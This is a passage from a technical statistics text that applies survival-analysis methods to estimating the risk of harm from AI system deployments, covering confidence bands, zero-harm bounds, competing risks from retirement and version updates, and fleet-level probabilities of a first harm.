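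The study compared the Hall–Wellner band with several bootstrap bands, including the multiplier bootstrap. Another, the exchangeable bootstrap, gives every unit a random weight and then recomputes both the events and the number at risk, so resampling whole units with replacement is a special case of it. The study tested each bootstrap with and without a correction called box calibration. The table shows coverage of nominal 95% bands with half the units censored.

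| Band | 15 units, falling hazard | 25 units, constant hazard | 100 units, constant hazard | 500 units, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of events before time 1 | 7 | 11 | 43 | 216 |
| Hall–Wellner | 78.3% | 87.2% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| Exchangeable bootstrap | 53.7% | 81.6% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| Exchangeable, box calibration | 89.2% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Multiplier bootstrap | 83.3% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
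| Multiplier, box calibration | 94.4% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% |

Lin and colleagues recommend the exchangeable bootstrap with box calibration, whose coverage is closest to 95% in most settings. An exception is the left-hand column, which is most like harm data, with few events and a risk that is highest at the start. The multiplier bootstrap with box calibration does better there. Its bands are too wide elsewhere, but an analyst with very few harms would probably accept that.

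The bands also understate the risk more often than they overstate it. A sample that happens to contain few harms gives a low estimate and a small standard error, so the band is narrowest when it is too low. In simulations by Dudek and colleagues with 25 units and a constant hazard, the true curve rose above the Hall–Wellner band in 11.5% of samples and fell below it in 0.4%. To correct this, they set the upper and lower multipliers separately, so that simulated curves cross each limit equally often. The true curve then rose above the band in 4.0% of samples and fell below it in 2.4%. The log-transformed equal-precision band did about as well, at 3.8% and 3.2%.

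### The gap before each harm

Much of the bootstrap's shortfall arises because the true cumulative hazard rises smoothly between harms while the estimate stays flat, so the estimate is usually too low just before each harm. An ordinary bootstrap compares a resampled curve with the original estimate. Both curves jump on the same dates, so the comparison includes only the differences after each jump and misses the lag before it.

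Suppose that the true hazard in the running example is 0.006 a month.

| Month of harm | True H | Estimate just before | Error just before | Estimate just after | Error just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.000 |

After the jumps, the largest error is 0.007. The largest error anywhere on the curve is 0.025, just before month 10.

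Box calibration adds the missing comparison. Write Ĥ for the estimate and H* for a resampled curve. The ordinary bootstrap records the largest value of |H*(tⱼ) − Ĥ(tⱼ)| over the harm times tⱼ. Box calibration records the largest value of

max{ Ĥ(tⱼ) − H*(tⱼ), H*(tⱼ) − Ĥ(tⱼ₋₁) }

The second term compares the resampled curve at each harm with the estimate just before that harm, as if the resampled curve had risen steadily while the estimate stayed flat. A similar term covers the stretch from the last harm to the end of the range. The band then extends above and below Ĥ by the value that 5% of the resampled curves exceed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of a sample against a proposed distribution, also compares both sides of each jump.

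The correction matters less as samples grow, because each jump shrinks like 1/n while the band's width shrinks only like 1/√n. In the running example, the jump at month 10 is 0.025, which is large compared with the band's width. Box calibration widens the exchangeable bootstrap band from about ±0.06 to about ±0.09 and raises the upper limit for F(10) from about 12% to about 14%.

### Four harms in a hundred

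Even the hardest of these simulations has far more events than a typical safety record. With heavy censoring, half the units still have the event, and the simulated failure curves reach between 54% and 76% by time 1. In the running example, 4 of 100 deployments cause harm, and the curve ends at about 6%.

The fixed-width band becomes less reliable as the system gets safer. Suppose an analyst follows 100 deployments for ten months, none of them ends early, and the true probability of harm in that time is 4%. The band's upper limit at month 10 is too low whenever the sample contains no harms or only one, which happens 8.7% of the time. If the true probability is 2%, the band fails whenever the sample contains no harms, which happens 13% of the time. At 1%, it fails 37% of the time. Box calibration cannot prevent this, because a bootstrap has no harms to resample when the sample contains none.

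The MIT lecture notes *Survival analysis and the Kaplan–Meier estimator* (2012) give a rule of thumb for when the normal approximation is safe. If d of the n units at risk have the event at some step, d(n − d)/n should be at least 5. When harms occur one at a time, that figure is below 1 at every step.

### A guarantee for any sample size

Without censoring, there is a band that needs no large-sample approximation. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the underlying inequality in 1956, and Pascal Massart found its best constant in 1990. If n independent deployments all run until their first harm, and the estimate of F(t) is the share that have caused harm by time t, then

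P(largest error in F at any time > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

This holds for every n and every shape of failure curve. Setting the right-hand side to δ gives the half-width, in the form used in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025):

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 100 deployments, the 95% confidence band has a half-width of 13.6 percentage points. Narrowing that to one percentage point takes about 18,400 deployments, or about 15,000 if only the upper limit matters.

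Dudley (2011), in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, explains why the factor 2 cannot be smaller. He also found that Massart's published argument for one step was wrong, although computed values supported its conclusion. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, and Le Boudec (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*, have since given new proofs.

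The inequality gives needlessly wide bands for rare harms because it allows the same error everywhere on the curve. With 18,400 deployments and a true F(t) of 1%, the standard error at that point is 0.07 percentage points, so the band extends almost 14 standard errors on each side. Reeve's local version adapts its error bound to the failure curve over the interval of interest, which should help most where F is close to zero.

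Censoring makes such guarantees harder to obtain. Bitouzé, Laurent and Massart (1999), in *A Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz type inequality for the Kaplan-Meier estimator*, weight the error at each time by K(t), the probability that observation would last beyond t:

P(largest value of K(t) · |error in F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2.5 exp(−2nε² + C√n ε)

The weight allows the error to grow as fewer observations remain. In the running example, K is about 0.41 at month 10, so the band there is about 2.4 times as wide as at the start. The theorem proves that a constant C exists but does not give its value, so the theorem alone is not enough to calculate a band. Even with C set to zero, which is too optimistic, the half-width at month 10 would be 34 percentage points.

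Another version, in *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026), has explicit constants but requires at least 864/(εη⁵) units, where η is at most 1 and falls as censoring becomes heavier. For an error of one percentage point, that means at least 86,400 units. Goldberg and Kosorok's *An Exponential Bound for Cox Regression* (2012) proves a bound for curves from a Cox model, but it holds only for sufficiently large samples, and the paper leaves a bound for every sample size as an open problem.

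An analyst who knows the censoring law, the probability distribution of when observation ends, can build better bands. Hultberg and colleagues weight each observed harm by the inverse of its probability of being observed, so a harm with a 70% chance of falling within the observation period counts as 1.43 harms. Their bands cover the average of the deployments' failure curves, which can differ from one another. The analyst knows the censoring law if they assigned observation periods at random, but not if customers choose when to cancel.

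### Exact limits from the observed counts

Matthews, in *Exact nonparametric confidence bands for the survivor function* (2013), builds a band from a likelihood test that compares a whole proposed curve with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The band consists of the curves that the test does not reject. Matthews computes the critical value for the pattern of harms and censored records in the sample, whereas classical bands use one from a Brownian limit. His software returns a pair of limits for each level of the Kaplan–Meier curve.

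Fay, Brittain and Proschan's beta product method, also from 2013, gives an interval for one date at a time. *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution*, which announced the method's software, notes that earlier methods can have badly inflated error rates for the lower survival limit when events are few. The beta product interval has guaranteed coverage without censoring, when it is the exact binomial interval, and also when the analyst withdraws a planned number of units at each event. For ordinary independent censoring, the evidence of adequate coverage comes from simulations.

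The method treats each harm as a random drop in the survival curve. With nⱼ deployments at risk, the fraction of the curve that remains after the drop has a beta distribution with parameters nⱼ and 1. The upper limit for F also allows for one further harm immediately after the date in question. In the running example, the risk sets have sizes 100, 90, 70 and 40, plus 39 for the possible next harm. The 95% interval for F(10) runs from 1.5% to 16.9%.

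A rougher method gives almost the same answer. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* describes Peto's effective sample size, the number of units still free of the event divided by the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Here that is 39/0.941, so the 100 deployments give about as much information as 41 followed for the full ten months. With that sample size, Wilson's interval, which the same guide recommends for small proportions, runs from 1.8% to 17.5%.

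Both intervals apply to a single date, yet their upper limits are higher than those of three bands meant to cover the whole curve: the fixed-width band (12.5%), the Hall–Wellner band (12.6%) and the untransformed equal-precision band (14.2%). Those bands are too narrow with four harms. The beta product method has a later mid-p variant, described on R-universe, that is less conservative and comes closer to nominal coverage.

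An analyst can combine a few such limits into a band. Suppose the analyst chose months 2 and 10 before seeing the data, and the upper limits are 5.4% at month 2 and 16.9% at month 10. Each is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, so it is too low at most 2.5% of the time, and both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. Since F never falls, the month 2 limit also applies at every earlier time, and the month 10 limit applies at every time between the two dates. This band has only two steps and no useful lower limit, but it doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

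### When no deployment has caused harm

With no harms at all, the usual formulas give an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. The MIT notes reject the equivalent interval for a binomial probability, from 0 to 0, as unjustified. The exact calculation is short. If a share F of deployments cause harm by some date, n independent deployments all reach that date without harm with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit:

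F < 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 299 harm-free deployments, the upper limit on F is just below 1%. F never decreases over time, so the same limit applies to every earlier date, and one observation at month 12 bounds the whole first year. A two-sided band with a half-width of 1% needs 18,400 deployments, about 60 times as many.

The guide to antimalarial trials assigns half of the permitted error to a lower limit that can only be zero, so it uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which raises the requirement to 368 deployments. With censoring, the guide replaces n with the effective sample size, which without harms is the number of deployments that reached the date. If a vendor has 400 customers and 299 of them complete the year, the 101 that left early do not tighten the limit for month 12.

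The saving depends on there being no harms. A single harm among the 299 deployments raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and a plan that allows for one harm needs 473 deployments to show that F is below 1%. Systems whose true probability of harm is below 1% will still often fail the trial. If the true probability of harm within the year is 0.5%, half the limit the vendor wants to prove, there is only a 22% chance that all 299 deployments will complete the year without harm. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A vendor who keeps starting new trials until one has no harms no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

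The harm-free period before the first harm is still informative after that harm occurs. If 299 deployments are observed from the start, the first harm comes before the 1% point of the failure curve with 95% probability. The time of that harm is therefore a lower bound for the 1% point with 95% confidence, and the analyst doesn't need to choose a time in advance. In the running example, all 100 deployments were under observation until the first harm at month 2, so F was below 3.0% at every earlier time, with 95% confidence.

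### Beyond the last follow-up

Follow-up in the running example ends at month 12, so no deployment was observed at month 18. Software may extend the last flat step of the Kaplan–Meier curve to the right, but the MIT notes report no way to give an unbiased estimate once no deployments are at risk.

After month 12, the only remaining information is that F, the probability of a first harm by a given date, cannot fall. The lower limit at month 12 therefore holds at every later date, but the upper limit jumps to 100%. The beta product interval for the probability of a first harm within two years runs from 1.5% to 100%.

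A narrower band requires an assumption about the shape of the hazard. A common choice is the Weibull model, in which H(t) = (t/b)ᵏ. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision* drew groups of 20 to 100 patients from large cancer trials. The usual nonparametric estimates at 12 months were uninformative for 20–40% of trial arms when the outcome was overall survival, and for 23–61% when it was event-free survival, which also counts events such as a relapse. Fitting a Weibull model made it possible to calculate intervals in such cases.

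Those researchers could check their results against full trials with many events, but an analyst who has observed only four harms cannot. For example, three Weibull curves that all pass through the estimated H(10) of 0.060 stay inside the fixed-width band up to month 10 but diverge afterwards.

| Assumed shape | Probability of a first harm within 24 months |
|---|---|
| Falling hazard, k = 0.5 | 9% |
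| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 13% |
| Rising hazard, k = 2 | 29% |

The vendor would presumably prefer the first curve and the insurer the last, and neither can show from these data that the other is wrong. Measuring time in sessions can sometimes extend the curve without a parametric model, because heavy users complete in months as many sessions as light users would in years. This works only if the two groups face the same risk per session.

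### Driverless miles and the constant rate

The best-known calculation of this kind in AI safety assumes a constant rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If fatalities occur at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is exp(−rm), and setting this to 0.05 gives

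m = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

The zero-harm bound applies here too, with miles in place of deployments. If the harm rate is constant, every mile is equally informative, regardless of which car drives it or when. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

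Ten years later, commercial service has supplied most of those miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, 1.3% short of RAND's 275 million, and they have almost certainly passed it since. But RAND's figure applies only if none of the crashes are fatal. Waymo's rate of 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles corresponds to between two and four such crashes, allowing for rounding. If one of them was fatal, the requirement rises to 435 million miles. The human benchmark covers all American roads, including rural highways, whereas Waymo drives mainly in cities. Its miles also span many versions of its software.

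Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, about 32 times Waymo's total. At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the number of events determines the relative precision. At the rate in the running example, observing 96 first harms would require following about 1,600 deployments for ten months each.

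## When a deployment can end before it does harm

A deployment may end before an analyst has followed it for ten months, because the vendor retires the model for a newer version or the customer cancels the contract. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as any event that makes the event of interest impossible. Its example is a man with prostate cancer who dies of heart disease and so can no longer die of the cancer. Retirement is usually a competing event for harm, because a system that nobody runs can't cause new harm.

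If the analyst merely loses contact with an organisation, its system is still running and may yet cause harm, so the record is censored. The earlier estimates for the 100 deployments treated all 57 early endings this way, whatever the reason. Some harms can still occur after a system is retired. For example, code that a software agent wrote in March can fail in September even if the customer cancelled in June. For such harms, the analyst has to keep observing the organisation after the system is retired.

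### If kept running, or as deployments really end

"How likely is harm within a year?" now has two meanings. The first is how likely harm would be if every deployment were kept running for the year. Young and colleagues call this the risk under elimination of competing events, and older textbooks call it the net risk. The second is how likely harm is when many deployments end before causing any, which is the cumulative incidence.

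Both answers depend on the cause-specific hazards, one for each way a deployment can end. Let X be the time of the first harm or of retirement, whichever comes first. In the notation of Dobler and Pauly (2014), in *How to Bootstrap Aalen-Johansen Processes for Competing Risks*, slightly adapted, the hazard of harm is

h₁(t) = lim (Δ → 0) P(t ≤ X < t + Δ, and the ending is a harm | X ≥ t) / Δ

and h₂(t) is the same limit for retirement. A deployment is still running without harm at time t with probability

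E(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ (h₁(u) + h₂(u)) du)

To cause its first harm at time u, a deployment must first get to u without harm or retirement. The cumulative incidence of harm is therefore

I(t) = ∫₀ᵗ E(u) h₁(u) du

If every deployment kept running, the probability of harm by time t would be 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h₁(u) du), where h₁ is the hazard of harm. This formula does not include the retirement hazard, and it assumes that retirement is unrelated to the risk of harm.

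Suppose that the hazards are constant, at 0.02 a month for harm and 0.08 for retirement. Then

I(12) = (0.02 / 0.10) × (1 − exp(−0.10 × 12)) = 0.140

With retirement treated as censoring, one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve tends instead to 1 − exp(−0.02 × 12) = 0.213 as the sample grows.

| Month | Harm, as deployments really end | Harm, if all kept running | Retired without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
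| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 14.0% | 21.3% | 55.9% |
| 24 | 18.2% | 38.1% | 72.7% |
| 60 | 20.0% | 69.9% | 79.8% |
| Long run | 20% | 100% | 80% |

In the first month the two figures hardly differ, because few deployments have been retired. In the long run the cumulative incidence levels off at 0.2, because one in five deployments ends in harm, whereas a system that is never retired and has a constant hazard is certain to cause harm eventually.

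*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* points out that the complement of the cumulative incidence includes units that had the competing event, which makes it easy to misread. Here 86% of deployments have caused no harm by month 12, but that includes deployments that ended before doing any, and only 30% are still running.

The kept-running figure is hypothetical. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes it as the probability in an ideal world where the other events do not exist. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* adds that it requires the competing events to be independent, an assumption nobody can test from such data. Operators who retire systems at the first warning signs would violate that assumption. Still, the hypothetical is less far-fetched for software than for patients, because a vendor can keep an old version running for another year, while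 no doctor can remove every other cause of death.

### The Aalen–Johansen estimator

Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published the standard estimator of cumulative incidence in 1978. It replaces each part of the formula for I(t) with its estimate:

estimated I(t) = ∑ Ê(tⱼ−) · dⱼ / nⱼ, over all harm times tⱼ ≤ t

Here dⱼ/nⱼ is the same fraction as in the Nelson–Aalen estimator, and Ê(tⱼ−) is the estimated probability of still running without harm just before tⱼ. The calculation takes four steps:

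1. Put all harms and retirements in order of deployment age.
2. Count the deployments at risk just before each one.
3. Compute Ê with the Kaplan–Meier formula, counting both harms and retirements as events.
4. At each harm, multiply Ê just before it by dⱼ/nⱼ and add the result to the total.

In the running example, suppose that 38 of the 57 early endings were retirements and that in the other 19 cases the analyst lost contact with the organisation. Six deployments retired at month 3, 12 at month 5 and 20 at month 8. The analyst lost contact with 3, 7 and 9 organisations just after those dates.

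| Month | Event | At risk just before | Ê just before | Added to estimated I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 harm | 100 | 1.000 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 6 retirements | 99 | 0.990 | – |
| 4 | 1 harm | 90 | 0.930 | 0.0103 |
| 5 | 12 retirements | 89 | 0.920 | – |
| 7 | 1 harm | 70 | 0.796 | 0.0114 |
| 8 | 20 retirements | 69 | 0.784 | – |
| 10 | 1 harm | 40 | 0.557 | 0.0139 |

The Aalen–Johansen estimate of cumulative incidence at month 10 is 4.6%, compared with 5.9% from the Kaplan–Meier curve. Most of the difference comes from the last harm. It adds 2.4 percentage points to the Kaplan–Meier estimate, where the 40 deployments left at month 10 represent every deployment that ended early. It adds 1.4 points to the Aalen–Johansen estimate, where they represent only those that may still be running somewhere.

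If all 57 early endings had been retirements, the estimate would be exactly 4 in 100, because the estimator reproduces the observed proportions when there is no censoring, as Cui proves. Counting ended deployments as permanently safe also gives 4.0%. That figure is the correct cumulative incidence if every one of those deployments really was retired, but it is wrong for the probability of harm in ten months of running.

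The estimate depends on why each deployment ended, and vendors do not always give the reason. If five of the 20 retirements at month 8 were responses to a harm that had just occurred, the estimate would rise from 4.6% to 10.2%. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis* (2025) deals with cases where whether a cause is missing depends on the cause itself. It repeats a regression analysis under a range of assumptions about the missing causes and draws a band that is simultaneous across those assumptions, not across dates.

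### Which figure to quote

An insurer whose policy lapses when the deployment ends needs the cumulative incidence. With the constant hazards above, 1,000 such policies would produce about 140 first claims in a year. Pricing them for 213 would overcharge customers by about half. The estimate of 140 is valid only while the retirement rate stays the same, so the insurer should recalculate it if the vendor begins to offer long-term support.

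A regulator who has to decide whether a system is safe enough to stay on the market needs the kept-running figure, because it does not depend on how quickly the vendor replaces its products. Consider two systems with constant hazards:

| | Harm hazard per month | Retirement hazard per month | Cumulative incidence at 12 months | Harm by 12 months if kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 14.0% | 21.3% |
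| System B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 9.0% | 38.1% |

System B is twice as dangerous in every month of use, yet its cumulative incidence is lower because the average deployment would be retired after two and a half months if it caused no harm. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that only 9% of deployments cause harm within a year. If customers stop using AI when System B is retired, its short life does protect people. If they move straight to a successor with the same hazard, 38% of them will still experience a first harm within the year, and the 9% figure is lower only because their risk is split among several products.

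Young and colleagues make the same distinction for treatments. A comparison of cumulative incidences measures a total effect, which includes any effect that works through the competing event. A drug could reduce deaths from prostate cancer in this sense without affecting the cancer, if it caused more patients to die of heart disease first. Publishing the retirement curve beside the harm curve lets readers see such a case. For System B, the retirement curve would show about 90% of deployments retired without harm by month 12.

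The developer decides when to retire a version, so it needs the cause-specific hazards themselves, from which it can calculate either probability under any schedule it is considering. These hazards are also the easiest part to estimate. Andersen shows in *Competing Risks as multi state model* that the likelihood of competing-risks data depends only on them, so the ordinary Nelson–Aalen estimator applies to each. The estimate of 0.060 for the cumulative hazard of harm at month 10 therefore does not depend on how many of the 57 endings were retirements.

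### Bands for cumulative incidence

The tables that give the multiplier for a Kaplan–Meier band do not work for cumulative incidence. Dobler and Pauly's formula for the error at a date s explains why. Let R(u) be the cumulative incidence of retirement, Y(u) the number at risk, and M₁ and M₂ the accumulated surprises in harms and retirements. In large samples

estimated I(s) − I(s) ≈ ∫₀ˢ (1 − R(u) − I(s)) / Y(u) dM₁(u) − ∫₀ˢ (I(s) − I(u)) / Y(u) dM₂(u)

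An unexpected harm at time u raises the estimate immediately, but also lowers it a little by removing a deployment that might have caused its first harm between u and s. An unexpected retirement only lowers the estimate. The weights on both kinds of surprise contain I(s), so the weight of every past surprise changes as s increases. The error's changes over separate time intervals are therefore no longer independent, unlike those of Brownian motion.

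Danyu Lin solved this in 1997 by applying the multiplier bootstrap to both kinds of surprise. In the running example, that takes 42 random numbers, one for each of the four harms and 38 retirements. Lin used normal multipliers, but Dobler, Pauly and Scheike (2019), in *Confidence bands for multiplicative hazards models*, report that centred Poisson multipliers have done better in small samples.

The standard error at month 10 is 2.2 percentage points, and the four harms account for more than 99% of the variance. A constant-width band from normal multipliers would have an upper limit a little above 9%, which is too low. Even without censoring, the exact binomial interval for four harms in 100 reaches 9.9% at a single date.

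Some resampling schemes that look equivalent give the wrong answer even in large samples. Dobler and Pauly studied what happens when the analyst writes the error as a sum of contributions from individual deployments, subtracts their average, and redraws them with replacement. Subtracting the average removes some of the variance. On the scale where the variance does not shrink with sample size, the shortfall at date s is ½ξ(s)², where

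ξ(s) = ∫₀ˢ (1 − H₁(u) − H₂(u)) dI(u)

and H₁ and H₂ are the cumulative hazards of harm and retirement. With the constant hazards of 0.02 and 0.08, ξ(12) is 0.072. The shortfall is then 0.0026 out of a variance of 0.120, so the band is only about 1% too narrow. The defect becomes serious when the event is common. If harm were the only possible ending, the scheme would lose 29% of the variance at the average time to harm. Dobler and Pauly also tried the scheme in tests that compare two groups, after correcting for the lost variance. The tests still rejected a true hypothesis in 4.9% to 7.4% of simulations at a nominal 5%, compared with 4.1% to 6.2% for Lin's method.

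The result does not rule out the ordinary bootstrap, a different procedure that redraws whole deployments and recomputes the estimator each time. Lin and colleagues prove that this bootstrap gives the right covariance for the Nelson–Aalen estimator, and they list the Aalen–Johansen estimator among the natural extensions. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) already uses it to build a simultaneous band for cumulative incidence on the complementary log-log scale, log(−log(1 − I)), which performed much better than the other scales tried. The band did well in many simulations, but there is no formal theory for it yet.

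With three-month trials, many deployments end at exactly the same age, but the usual theory assumes that no two events coincide. *A Discontinuity Adjustment* (2017) adapts the multiplier bootstrap to tied times. *Wild Bootstrap for Counting Process-Based Statistics* (2023) derives bands for curves that depend on the type of customer, under the Fine–Gray model, a regression model for cumulative incidence.

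When the analyst knows how every deployment ended, these methods are unnecessary. A retired deployment can be treated as one whose first harm never comes, so the cumulative incidence is an ordinary distribution function with no censoring. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band then holds for any sample size, and exact binomial limits hold at any single date. For the harm-free vendor, 299 of whose 400 customers completed the year, the upper limit for the kept-running probability was 1.0%. If the other 101 all retired the system, they also count towards the cumulative incidence, and its upper limit is 0.75%. The smaller limit is correct, but part of its precision comes from deployments that hardly ran.

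### Several kinds of harm

An operator may want separate curves for data leaks and injuries. If the harm hazard of 0.02 consists of 0.015 for leaks and 0.005 for injuries, then by month 12 the first harm has been a leak in 10.5% of deployments and an injury in 3.5%, which add up to the 14.0% for any harm. The kept-running probabilities, 16.5% for leaks and 5.8% for injuries, add up to 22.3%. This is more than the 21.3% for any harm because a deployment that kept running could cause both.

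The 3.5% is the probability that the first harm is an injury. If the operator keeps using the system after a leak and the hazards don't change, the probability of an injury at any time before retirement is 3.8%. A leak is a competing event for injury only if the operator shuts the system down because of it.

Merging the harms into one outcome avoids this problem, but retirement still influences the result. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* makes this point about composite outcomes in general. Young and colleagues also describe a composite that includes the competing event, which here is retirement. That composite would count 70% of deployments by month 12, and four out of five of those would have been retired without causing harm.

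Bands for several harm types must all hold at once if someone will single out the worst type. Bluhmki and colleagues show that the errors of the Nelson–Aalen estimates for different event types are independent in large samples, so two 97.5% bands for cumulative hazards jointly have about 95% coverage. Cumulative incidences are not independent, because more first harms of one type leave fewer deployments to cause the other. To get joint bands, the analyst can use the same random multipliers for every curve and take the largest error over all types and dates.

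### When a new version arrives

A version update can count as retirement or as a change within a continuing deployment. Suppose again that a vendor replaces its model every four months, and that each version has a harm hazard of 0.02 a month. If each update ends a deployment, the cumulative incidence of harm for each version reaches 7.7% by four months and stays there. If the deployment continues through updates, the probability of a first harm within a year is 21.3%.

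Replacing versions often can increase the risk to each customer. Suppose the hazard is 0.04 in the first month after an update, while staff learn what has changed, and 0.01 a month after that. A customer that keeps one version for a year has a 13.9% probability of harm. With a new version every four months, the probability over the year rises to 18.9%. The probability for each version is only 6.8%, so a vendor that reports by version would appear to have halved the risk.

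In this example the hazard depends on the time since the last update, so the clock should restart at each one. Bluhmki and colleagues describe the same change of time scale for patients whose risk depends on how long they have been ill, and show that the standard methods then apply. If the analyst wants to compare versions but keep the deployment's age as the clock, an organisation that moves to version 2 in month 5 should join the risk set for version 2 only from month 5. Counting it from month 0 would credit version 2 with five harm-free months that belong to version 1.

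A multistate model allows both views. Each deployment is in one of four states: running the original version, running a newer version, harmed or retired. Here the Aalen–Johansen estimator multiplies matrices of transition probabilities in time order to estimate the share of deployments in each state at each date. The usual theory requires the Markov assumption, that future risk depends only on the present state and the time. This assumption would fail if the first weeks after an update were the most dangerous, because risk would also depend on the time since the update. Vilsmeier, Schmeller and colleagues (2025), in *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, explain that the estimated shares remain consistent without the assumption, provided that censoring is random, meaning unrelated to a unit's whole history (here,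 a deployment's).

They also examined a shortcut that adds and subtracts Kaplan–Meier curves to estimate the share of patients in a given state. In an example with three patients, it gave probabilities of 117% and −50%. It also gave negative values in 187 of 1,000 simulated data sets with 200 patients each.

In such a model, a deployment can have several events, such as two updates and then a harm, and the bands need a separate random multiplier for each event. Bluhmki and colleagues prove that using a single multiplier for each deployment gives the wrong covariance. In *A Wild Bootstrap Approach for the Aalen-Johansen Estimator*, Bluhmki, Schmoor and colleagues first apply the multipliers to the estimated cumulative hazards, then convert the simulated errors into errors in the state probabilities.

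## From one deployment to the first harm anywhere

Every curve so far describes a single deployment. The public, regulators and the vendor's board more often ask when harm will first occur anywhere in the fleet, meaning across all deployments of a system.

### The first harm among N deployments

Suppose that N deployments start on the same day and cause harm independently of one another. The fleet is free of harm at time t only if every deployment is, so the probabilities multiply:

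P(no harm in the fleet by t) = S(t)^N = exp(−N·H(t))

In the running example H(10) is 0.060, so a single deployment has a 94% chance of causing no harm in its first ten months. A fleet of 50 would cause about three harms by month 10 on average, and its probability of causing none is exp(−3.02) = 0.049.

If deployments start on different dates, the sum of each deployment's cumulative hazard at its own age replaces N·H(t). With a constant hazard of 0.006 a month and five new deployments a month for ten months, that sum is 1.65, and the fleet's chance of no harm is 19%. If some deployments retire early, 1 − I(t) replaces S(t), where I(t) is the cumulative incidence. With the Aalen–Johansen estimate of 4.6%, the fleet has about a 10% chance of no harm by month 10.

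The expected number of harms is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none.

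The data could not provide the median first-harm time for one deployment, but they can for a fleet. A fleet of 50 reaches its median when F(t) is 1 − 0.5^(1/50), or 1.4%, and the estimated curve passes that level at month 4. For a fleet of 1,000, the level is 0.07%. The estimated probability that the larger fleet has caused no harm stays at 1 until month 2 and drops at once to 0.00005, because the only relevant part of the curve comes before the first harm in the sample. The data therefore provide almost no information about when in those two months a fleet of that size would cause its first harm.

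### Why a fleet's band is so wide

Raising probabilities to the power N preserves their order, so whenever a band encloses S(t), raising its endpoints to the power N gives a band that encloses S(t)^N. This conversion works for any band and keeps its coverage. The table shows the result for the fixed-width band.

| Month | One deployment: estimate | Band | Fleet of 50: estimate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
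| 0 | 1 | 0.930 to 1 | 1 | 0.026 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.921 to 1 | 0.607 | 0.016 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.910 to 1 | 0.348 | 0.009 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.965 | 0.898 to 1 | 0.170 | 0.004 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.049 | 0.001 to 1 |

At month 10, the band for one deployment is 12.5 percentage points wide, which is narrow enough that an insurer could use it, but the band for the fleet of 50 covers nearly every possible probability. The half-width of 0.073 on the cumulative hazard scale is an uncertainty of 0.073 harms per deployment, or 3.6 harms across the fleet. An estimate of the probability of no harm is informative only if the analyst knows the expected number of harms to within a fraction of one.

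Narrowing the interval requires more harms in the data, because the relative error of H(t) is roughly one over the square root of their number. With 100 harms and the same estimate, a pointwise 95% interval for the fleet at month 10 would run from about 0.03 to 0.09.

The lower limit for F(t) hardly mattered for one customer, but it is the useful one for a fleet. The fixed-width band puts it at zero, so S(t) could be 1. Since 1 to any power is still 1, the band doesn't rule out a fleet that is certain to cause no harm by time t. The beta product interval for F(10) runs from 1.5% to 16.9%. If the deployments are independent, a fleet of 50 then has a probability between 0.0001 and 0.47 of causing no harm within ten months, so the analyst can conclude that the fleet is more likely than not to cause harm in that time.

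### Harms with a shared cause

Deployments of the same system probably aren't independent. Copies of a system share a model, and often its prompts and tools as well, so a flaw that causes harm at one organisation is present at all the others. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without support for conditional independence, and the same caution applies to deployments.

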